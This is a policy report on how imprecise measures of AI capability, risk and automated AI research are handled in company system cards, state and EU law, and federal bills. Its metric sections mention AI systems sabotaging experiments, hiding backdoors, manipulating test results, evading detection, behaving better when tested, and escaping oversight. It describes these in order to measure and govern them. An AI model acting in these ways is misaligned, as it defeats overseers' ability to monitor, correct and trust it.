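# Reporting imprecise measures of AI capability and risk in company disclosures and regulation

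## What developers measure, how the measures err, and what the law asks them to report

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. With each major model, they usually publish a system card that reports the tests they ran and the safeguards they built. Much of the card consists of numerical measures of what the model can do, how dangerous it might be and, increasingly, how much AI speeds up AI development. Many of these measures have large errors. The errors mostly concerned specialists while publication was voluntary, but they became a legal issue when California, New York, Illinois and the European Union started to require reports from developers. Several similar bills are pending in the United States Congress.

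Lawmakers have roughly three options. They can require developers to report imprecise figures now, on the view that a rough number about a serious risk is better than none. They can require only figures that an outsider can check against records. Or they can leave measures of capability out of legal mandates altogether. The best choice depends a good deal on how unreliable the figures are and on what existing laws already require.

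### The numbers and their errors

Test scores are the most familiar kind of measure. A developer gives a model a fixed set of problems, such as 500 bugs in real software, and reports the share that the model fixes. This score is a capability metric, a number that measures what an AI system can do. Another capability metric is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. All such metrics measure a model together with its harness, the software that provides the model's tools, memory and instructions during the test and limits the number of attempts.

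A risk metric is a proxy for the likelihood or severity of harm. For example, a developer might put a model through a thousand simulated office tasks and count how often it takes an unauthorised action, such as opening a file of passwords.

The newest family of measures concerns automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. One such measure is the share of a company's new code that its own model wrote. Another is uplift, the factor by which AI help raises a person's or a company's output, which companies often estimate by asking their staff. An outsider can recompute the share of code, at least where the company keeps good records, so it is an auditable measure. Uplift found by survey is a self-estimate, which an outsider can test only by asking the staff again.

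All these figures can go wrong in the same ways, and a simple equation covers most of them:

reported value = true value + bias + random error

Averaging many measurements reduces random error, which varies from one measurement to the next, but not bias, which shifts every result in the same direction.

Suppose that a model would repair 60% of all software faults of a certain kind, and that testers estimate this true value from 200 such faults drawn at random. Chance decides which faults are in the test, so the result has a random error. For a share *p* and *n* independent questions, the typical size of this error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A test of 2,000 faults would reduce it to 1.1 points.

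Now suppose that the solutions to 20 of the 200 faults had leaked from the web into the model's training data, and that the model reproduces them all. On average it will repair those 20 and 60% of the other 180, for a total of 128 out of 200, or 64%. The leak has added a bias of four points. If the testers lengthen the test to 2,000 faults and a tenth of the solutions have again leaked, the bias is still four points.

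If luck adds another three points on the day, the developer reports 67%, which is 60 + 4 + 3. A conscientious developer will attach a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Applied correctly, the standard formula gives 60.5% to 73.5%, which just excludes the true value of 60%. The formula accounts only for random error, and the list of right and wrong answers doesn't reveal the leak. With 2,000 faults, the interval would typically run from about 62% to 66%, so the longer test would look more precise but exclude the true value by a wider margin.

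The equation leaves out a separate error, which is using an accurate measurement to stand for something it did not measure. Suppose that testers remove the leaked problems, test a model on ten thousand software faults, and correctly report that it repairs 60% of them. The marketing department then writes that the model can do 60% of a programmer's job. Each fault in the test came with a clear description and an automatic check of the repair, but a working programmer spends much of the day finding out what the customer wants or deciding whether a fault is worth repairing at all. The score accurately measures how often the model repairs such faults, but it lacks construct validity as a measure of the job. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to stand for, and adding more questions or reporting a wider interval would not improve it.

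Risk is also hard to measure because the events of interest are rare. If a model takes no unauthorised action in 300 independent trials, its observed rate is zero, but a model with a true rate of 1% would also take none about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A developer who reports "0%" without the number of trials therefore tells the reader very little about how the model will behave over millions of tasks.

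A regulator using any of these figures therefore needs to know which quantity the developer measured, with what harness, how many times, and what might have raised or lowered the result. The laws can fairly be judged by whether they require developers to report this information.

### California's law and the two that followed it

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". In *Trust but Verify*, a study of the law's implementation for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law leaves frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold most of the technical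 expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

Under California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The law leaves the developer to choose both the thresholds and the tests that show whether a model has reached them. It does not list any tests or set a minimum score or unit of measurement.

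The statute sets numerical thresholds for the size of a catastrophe. A risk counts as catastrophic if a developer's model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The statute sets no numerical threshold for likelihood and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Two developers could both write honest frameworks even if one read that phrase as one chance in a hundred and the other as one in ten thousand.

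Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. A developer could meet the requirement for results by publishing a table of scores and intervals, and probably also by writing a paragraph to the effect that the model stayed below the company's threshold.

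A third duty covers models that a company uses internally, which is where most automated AI research happens. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The statute does not require developers to report how much of their research their models perform or how fast that share is growing, and proposals to require these figures go beyond current law.

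SB 53 does not require developers to state the uncertainty of a result. Its closest provision bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless a statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a developer who publishes a rough figure in good faith, which is sensible in a field where most figures are rough. It is less clear whether the exception also protects a developer who publishes a score without the error range its own engineers had computed. A prosecutor could argue that the omission is misleading. According to a September 2026 explainer by CNA, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

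In the law's preamble, the legislature found that not all developers report in a consistent and sufficient way, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was needed. The operative sections make reporting mandatory but do not standardise it. A developer may cite industry best practice and is "encouraged, but not required" to match it in its disclosures, so two developers can meet the same duty with unrelated figures.

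The law requires less verification than disclosure. A framework must describe the developer's approach to third-party assessment, and a transparency report must state the extent of third-party involvement, but a developer could meet both duties without involving any third party. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. The summaries that the Office of Emergency Services receives do not allow its staff to recompute any results.

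Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful, though they see the same gap. They present SB 53, a law that mainly produces evidence, as a way to ease an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed. For this to work, they write, California must strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider the level of detail in the frameworks one of the design choices that will shape the scheme for years. The study comes from people close to its subject, one of whom has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. Still, the law can serve its purpose only if the evidence is good, and the statute leaves nearly everything about the quality of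 that evidence to implementation.

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has SB 315. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe both states' schemes as inspired by California's SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a guide to a federal bill that would displace all three schemes, groups them as closely related. If the two states' measurement rules also resemble California's, developers there will choose their own metrics and decide whether to state the uncertainty. The most visible difference from California is the deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

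### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for testing. They apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to affect the whole European market. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to test them adversarially. Annex XI lists the documentation that providers must keep ready for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. This includes the evaluation results, the criteria, metrics and method behind them, and the computing power used in training. So providers still choose the metrics, but they must explain their choice to a regulator.

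The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail on reporting. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories send the AI Office a model report before placing a model with systemic risk on the market. The report describes the model, explains how the developer identified and analysed the risks, and justifies the decision to release it. Signatories define their own risk tiers based on model capabilities. They may express a risk estimate as a score, a cell in a matrix of likelihood and severity, or a probability distribution.

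The Code differs from SB 53 in how it treats uncertainty. A signatory that judges a risk acceptable has to leave a safety margin that allows for the limits of its own assessment, such as the chance that testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. A test with a poor harness understates a model's capability however often the testers repeat it, and a confidence interval will not show this bias. A safety margin might cover it, but the developer sets the margin, and the model report goes to the AI Office and not to the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the margin is generous or token.

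### Computing power as a legal measure

Lawmakers use numerical thresholds for training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to decide who has to report. This number describes neither capability nor risk. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. Most of the laws and bills also add a financial test, to exempt smaller companies or single out the biggest.

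| Law or bill | Test of computing power | Test of money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, for the fuller duties |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | None |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion for "large" developers; above $5 billion and at least $10 billion for "very large" ones |
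| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | Training worth over $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year, for operators who offer it to others |

Computing power is an attractive measure because auditors can check it against purchase orders, electricity bills and data-centre logs, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. SB 53 shows that lawmakers value this kind of verification. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. The statute sets no such standard for the risk assessments.

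Even this number is an estimate, however. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose models describe two ways to reach it. A provider can work from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × average utilisation

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 60 days at 40% of their peak speed. The training uses about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over California's threshold of 10²⁶. But engineers know utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, only approximately. If the true figure is 35%, the total is about 0.91 × 10²⁶ operations and the model falls outside the law.

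The other way to estimate training compute starts from the model's design. Training a dense transformer, a common type of neural network, takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) of text. Two of these are for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four are for the backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or 1.02 × 10²⁶. The two methods use different records, so an auditor can check one against the other, which isn't possible with a survey of staff. SB 53 doesn't prescribe a method of estimation, only that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

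These errors matter only for models close to the threshold. Computing power has a deeper problem of construct validity, because it measures what went into a model, while the laws are meant to catch models for what they can do. Better training methods and cleaner data produce more capability from the same amount of computing, so over time a fixed threshold will miss models that would have alarmed the people who set it. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a large one, and the definition in SB 53 does not specify whether the large model's computing counts. Capability also depends on the harness and on how much computing a user devotes to running the model, both of which come after training. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem when it found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

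The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would address this problem by having a Commerce Department official review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Oddly, the bill would let the official raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense as hardware gets cheaper, because ordinary models begin to exceed the old thresholds. But better algorithms make dangerous capabilities achievable with less computation, which is a reason to lower the thresholds.

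The laws rely on the number with the smaller measurement error and the weaker connection to danger. That may be a reasonable way to decide whether a law applies, since companies need to know this in advance, and a developer whose model crosses the threshold without being dangerous just has to do some paperwork. The same number would be a poor basis for the report that the law then requires, because its readers want to know about capability and risk.

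### The federal bills

The United States has no federal law specifically for frontier developers. CNA wrote in September 2026 that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the case involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a rule for the company's sector. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could pursue a company whose claims about its safeguards prove inaccurate. This deters companies from publishing false figures but does not encourage disclosure.

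The most developed of the bills is the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced it on 23 July 2026, with Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as its leading sponsors. Much of it would apply SB 53's approach nationally. Large developers would publish a framework with risk thresholds they choose themselves, and a transparency report with the results of each assessment of catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements is narrower than California's because it would apply only to a developer who "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression in the transparency report.

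The bill adds some provisions on measurement that California's law lacks. Developers would have to make the summaries in the transparency report machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims", and give the Commerce Department the full version of anything they redact. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements for the frameworks. The Under Secretary could use these to prescribe particular metrics or a standard way to state their errors, although the bill requires neither.

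The bill's larger innovation is a class of licensed inspectors called independent verification organisations. Each "very large" developer would have to hire one, give it access to unredacted records and systems, and accept a report from it at least every six months. To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate, and could revoke the licence if changes in technology made the methods obsolete. The bill would therefore move the choice of metrics from the developer to the inspector. But it doesn't prescribe a common metric, so two inspectors with different plans could examine similar models and report figures that can't be compared.

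The inspectors would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Taken literally, this requires inspectors to estimate the probability of catastrophe and weigh it against the benefits on a common scale. Test scores provide neither the estimate nor the scale. The bill does require an inspector to describe its methods and any limits on its access or its ability to make a thorough assessment, and the lead assessor must certify that the report omits nothing material. These requirements are the closest the bill comes to asking for a statement of uncertainty. A careful inspector's description of these limits might be more useful than a confidence interval, because it can cover bias and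 doubts about whether the tests measured the right thing.

The bill has moved slowly. *US HB9925* (2026), a September record from the legislative tracker LegiScan, shows it with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the floor in December. The main obstacle is pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan published a new outline on 19 November that would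 keep more protective state laws, making the federal rules a minimum. A week later, no bill text had followed.

Separate proposals, including the AI Incident Reporting Act, cover incident reporting. CNA's explainer describes one bill, already introduced, that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Incident reports record things that happened, so construct validity is less of a worry than it is for test scores. But the count depends on how hard a company looks and what it calls an incident, so a developer with good monitoring could easily report more incidents than a careless one.

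Two further bills would give the FTC a role. A bipartisan group of senators, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, introduced one of them on 24 September 2026, and the commission would enforce it (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. Companies would disclose what data their models collect, what safeguards they have for children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse and dangerous operation. They would update these disclosures with each new model or substantial change. The duties WGMD lists concern practices and include no test scores or risk figures, so the question of how to state an error does not arise.

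The House has an older counterpart, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), unveiled in March 2026. It would leave the list of disclosures largely to the FTC, in consultation with the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* lists details of the computing power used in training among the items the sponsors consider essential. Computing power would then be public information as well as a threshold that triggers other duties. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), the industry association TechNet supports federal transparency rules in general, while Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, thought that companies might distrust the commission's rulemaking.

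None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Senate talks on a separate bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that begins in January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of those rules uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

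## The case for requiring imprecise metrics now

People who want developers to start reporting on automated AI research immediately accept that the available figures are rough. They argue that developers hold nearly all the evidence, that officials will have to make decisions with or without it, and that nobody will be able to collect the 2026 numbers in 2029. They think even a poor measurement is worth having, as long as readers know how poor it is.

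### Evidence that stays inside the companies

AI systems do research on a company's own machines, often before the company releases them, so outsiders learn about this research only if the company discloses it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much models improve because of AI-generated ideas. Several developers say that AI writes most of their new code, but this doesn't show how much faster the research is going.

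Companies publish information on the subject voluntarily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, drew on previously unreported internal data. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, call such releases "patchy". Their paper came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. They explain that companies have little reason to spend money collecting the information, that some of it would help competitors, and that a company may prefer to share figures that support its story to investors. The last reason supports requiring disclosure rather than relying on goodwill. If a developer reports only when its figures are favourable, its average report will be too favourable, however carefully it measured each one. A duty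 to report every quarter would remove that particular bias.

An imprecise metric is enough to answer some questions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a November report from Apollo Research, uses Anthropic's voluntary disclosures to estimate how much of the company's AI agent activity people check. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of them. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most about one in a million. Even if this estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, an official would still learn that people read almost none of the activity directly, though not whether staff had picked the right 50 transcripts to read.

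### Decisions that will not wait

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain why officials may need such figures soon. The September paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They argue that preparations must be made in advance because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

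Whether one happens depends heavily on a quantity that economists call the returns to research effort. In the paper's simple model, AI does all the research, and better software amounts to a larger research workforce. The growth rate of software quality, *A*, is then

growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labour adds and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ/β. If *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If it is below 1, progress slows down.

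Averaging published central estimates for three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But for two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for *r* includes values below 1. If *r* were 0.8 and β were the same, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion. The model also leaves out limits on computing power and data, which might prevent an explosion even if *r* is high.

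Ho and Whitfill made these estimates from weak data. They measured research labour by counting authors on published papers. Better estimates would require data that only the companies have, on how they divide their research spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI agents. Even rough spending figures from companies would improve on a count of authors.

### The proposed metrics

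Alan Chan of the research group GovAI, first author of the September paper, had already worked on what to measure. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics and discuss the weaknesses of each. They expect the metrics to be most useful in combination, since no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

The capital share of research spending is the easiest to calculate:

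capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending

If AI takes over work that staff used to do, spending should shift from salaries to computing, which would raise computing's share of the two (the capital share). Companies already keep the accounts needed to calculate this share, and standard tax definitions of research could help make the figures comparable. However, the share also rises when a company begins a larger training run, wastes computing power or pays more for it. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, so its capital share is 75%. If computing prices rise by 20%, the share rises to 78%, even though AI has not taken over anyone's work.

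A breakdown of computing power by use would help to interpret such a rise. If computing for AI agents inside the company grew relative to computing for customers, that would suggest automation, whereas more computing for training might just mean a bigger model. Chan and colleagues warn that customer demand and efficiency gains also change these shares, and that companies may classify the same job differently. They rate this information as highly sensitive because it would show rivals how large and productive a company's research is.

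Software that classifies what is on researchers' screens would measure how they spend their time. If they spent less time writing code and designing experiments, and more time instructing AI systems and checking their output, that would be strong evidence of automation. The time they spend checking also measures the amount of oversight. But hours don't reliably indicate the quality of work, the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and time use also shifts when a company changes its priorities. Employees might also object to the monitoring.

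An AI subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine the research process, such as by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. More incidents would indicate a greater need for oversight, even if staff stopped every attempt. The count could be far too low, because AI systems may try to avoid detection. Sabotage is also hard to distinguish from incompetence or a misread instruction.

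Companies would also survey staff about AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or deploying a model. The survey could ask whether AI drafted the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might play down AI's role to protect their own reputations.

The other nine metrics have similar problems:

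| Metric | What it would show | Main error its authors admit |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Tests are tidier than real research, and solutions may leak into training data |
| Trials of AI, human and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Results depend on the skill of the people taking part |
| Staged sabotage | The share of deliberate sabotage that company controls catch | No evidence on whether AI would attempt sabotage without instructions |
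| Misalignment tests | How readily a model deceives or sabotages | Models may recognise a test and behave better during it |
| Computing efficiency | How much less computing the same performance needs each year | Better methods and larger training runs are hard to separate |
| Staff surveys on productivity | How much staff think AI helps | Novelty can inflate the answers and habit can depress them |
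| Defects in AI-generated work | How much bad work gets past review | Companies may define a defect, or a review, differently |
| Researcher headcount and performance | Whether fewer people can do the same research | Headcount also follows funding, and may rise until automation is nearly complete |
| AI permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

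Few of these errors are random, so averaging many reports would not remove them. Many of the metrics also lag, so a worrying trend may appear only when there is little time left to act. Chan and colleagues add that AI could take over most research tasks while one human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace of progress. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

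The CSET workshop produced its own list of indicators, and Toner and colleagues mark those that seem easy to collect now and those that seem especially valuable. Three indicators have both marks: the length of task that AI can complete, measurements of the pace of AI research, and the qualitative impressions of AI researchers. Impressions are very imprecise evidence, but the workshop's specialists still thought them worth collecting. A measure of the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff hand to AI is marked as valuable but not as easy to collect.

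### Who wants a legal duty

Support for collecting these figures is broader than support for requiring them by law. In its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggested to the US government ways to "incentivize" developers to publish data on automation. It also proposed that the government "request" figures such as the ratio of research spending on computing to spending on labour. The reporting requirement it suggested was for training runs above a certain size. Similarly, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says companies should share information on trends in automation, while Congress should legislate for transparency about risk management and incidents.

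Participants in the CSET workshop did not agree on whether disclosure should be voluntary or mandatory, and Toner and colleagues caution that strict duties could make companies more guarded. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* does not call for a legal duty either. Chan and colleagues ask companies and third parties to track the metrics and governments to support them, including through systems for confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals. They suggest that these systems could cover AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the allocation of computing power and the capital share.

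Chan and colleagues go further in the September paper, writing that policymakers "should consider requiring standardized reporting" to governments and third-party auditors. They note that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report. The indicators they list include the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of efficiency improvements. They think stronger requirements are most warranted for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability. They are still only advising policymakers to consider a requirement, and although Clark and Pachocki work for companies that it would cover, having their names on the paper does not commit their employers.

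Pistillo and colleagues make the firmest proposal: they want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force that would quickly write a minimum transparency standard. Companies would report against the standard directly to the government, in the reports that existing or proposed laws call for, or both. Using the reports called for by law would add specific measures to documents whose contents developers now largely choose, and would make the standard part of a legal duty.

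### What a noisy report is worth

Suppose that an official is uncertain about some quantity, and that the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. There is then roughly a two-in-three chance that the truth lies within 1 unit of the official's best guess. A company reports the quantity with a random error whose standard deviation is 2, so the report is only half as precise as the official's own guess. To combine the two, the official adds the reciprocals of their variances:

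1/new variance = 1/1² + 1/2² = 1.25

The new variance is 0.8, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.89. With four independent reports of the same quantity, perhaps from four groups of staff, the sum is 1 + 4/4 = 2, and the standard deviation falls to 0.71.

Now suppose all four groups overrate or underrate AI's help in the same way. The official doesn't know the direction of this shared bias, only that its standard deviation is 1. Averaging the four reports reduces the variance of the random error from 4 to 1 but leaves the bias, so the average has an error variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The official's new variance is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, and the standard deviation falls only to 0.82. A thousand such reports would reduce it to about 0.71, the same as four reports without the bias.

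Whether a fall in the standard deviation from 1 to 0.89 justifies a legal duty to report depends on the decision the report informs. Suppose the uncertain quantity is the net benefit of some intervention, and the official's best guess is zero. Knowing the truth would let the official intervene only when it helps, which is worth 0.40 units on average. The single noisy report is worth 0.18 units, or 45% as much. If the best guess were instead two standard deviations below zero, the report would almost never change the decision, and it would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of knowing the truth. The case for rough figures is therefore strongest where officials are close to undecided. Preparing for an intelligence explosion could well be such a decision, since estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

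### Why trends survive some kinds of bias

A constant bias doesn't distort a trend. Suppose a company always overstates by ten percentage points the share of its research that AI performs. If the true share rises from 20% to 30%, the company reports a rise from 30% to 40%. Both reported figures are wrong, but the ten-point increase is correct because the bias cancels out. Similarly, if a monitoring system always catches one in five subversion incidents and the true number doubles from 100 to 200, the count also doubles, from 20 to 40.

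When the bias changes, the official can no longer separate it from the trend. If the company improves its monitoring so that it catches two incidents in five, the count also rises from 20 to 40, even though there were 100 incidents both times. A new survey question or a new definition of research could have a similar effect. Staff may also come to expect more of AI tools and report a smaller boost from the same help. A reporting rule could deal with deliberate changes of method by requiring companies to report figures from both the old and new methods for one period, but gradual changes in people's judgement are harder to catch.

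The need for a trend is also the best reason to begin early. Suppose a quarterly figure has a random error of five points and the official fits a straight line to the series. After four reports, the estimated rise per quarter has a standard error of 2.2 points. After eight, it is 0.8 points, so starting a year earlier cuts the error by almost two-thirds. A late start can also miss the change altogether. According to Anthropic's figures, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, the share of its AI research work that its model Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A series that began in August would miss that rise.

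### Two assumptions

These calculations assume that the official knows how large the error is. Suppose the report has a standard error of 2, as before, but the official believes it is 0.5. The official will then give the report a weight of 80% instead of the correct 20%, and end up with a typical error of about 1.6, compared with 1 if there were no report. In this example, the report does harm whenever the official believes the standard error is below about 1.2. Requiring companies to publish a figure without its error could therefore leave officials worse informed than before.

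Readers who know the size of a metric's error may still disagree about what the figure means. At the CSET workshop, people who expected rapid progress saw a growing share of automated tasks as the start of an acceleration, while others thought that AI was automating the easy tasks first and would soon stall. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle this dispute, but the participants agreed that the data would still be worth gathering.

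The calculations also assume that the company measures and reports in the same way whether or not a law requires it to. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent third parties help corroborate the results. If a company became more tempted to understate automation as it automated more of its research, the bias would grow too, and its reports would show the least growth when automation was rising fastest.

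## The case for requiring only figures an outsider can check

A law could make understatement harder by requiring figures that a company can change only by tampering with its records. A developer that wanted to look less automated could reword a staff survey to get lower answers. But it could lower the reported share of its computing power that runs without human direction only by altering its data-centre logs or changing its definitions, and the law could set those definitions.

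Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, set out a version of this position in 2026 in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law. The law would set minimum safety standards, provide for government inspection, and require disclosure about automated AI research. ARI prefers auditable figures for the reports on automation, but it accepts imprecise metrics in the capability test results that developers would still publish when they release a model.

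ARI gives three reasons for treating automation separately. Automated research could speed up every other risk the law covers, perhaps faster than officials can revise the standards. Human oversight also shrinks as automation grows, leaving less opportunity to set up reporting when it is needed more. Finally, the data would be evidence on whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway acceleration or stalls.

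### What developers would file

The duty would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI expects only a handful of companies to qualify. Each would send the federal government a confidential quarterly report on the automation of its research, covering four categories of activity. Congress would define these categories broadly in statute, so that they still apply when companies change how they build AI. The blueprint names only one of the categories, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. A regulator would write the subcategories and the measurement rules.

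Auditable measures would form the core of the report. ARI's main example is the share of computing power in each research category that is used for autonomous work. Suppose one category uses 10 million chip-hours in a quarter, and AI agents working without human direction account for 1.5 million of them. The share is 15%, and an examiner with the same logs and the same definition would get the same answer. The developer could add self-estimates, such as the hours researchers would have needed to do the AI's work, but only as a supplement.

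The report would also cover human review. A developer would give the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined and report on its oversight against a test with conditions such as these:

- People can and do intervene before the AI's work enters the wider research process.
- The volume and speed of the work leave supervisors able to assess each action.
- Supervisors have the information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
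- The review procedures keep people in material control of autonomous decisions.

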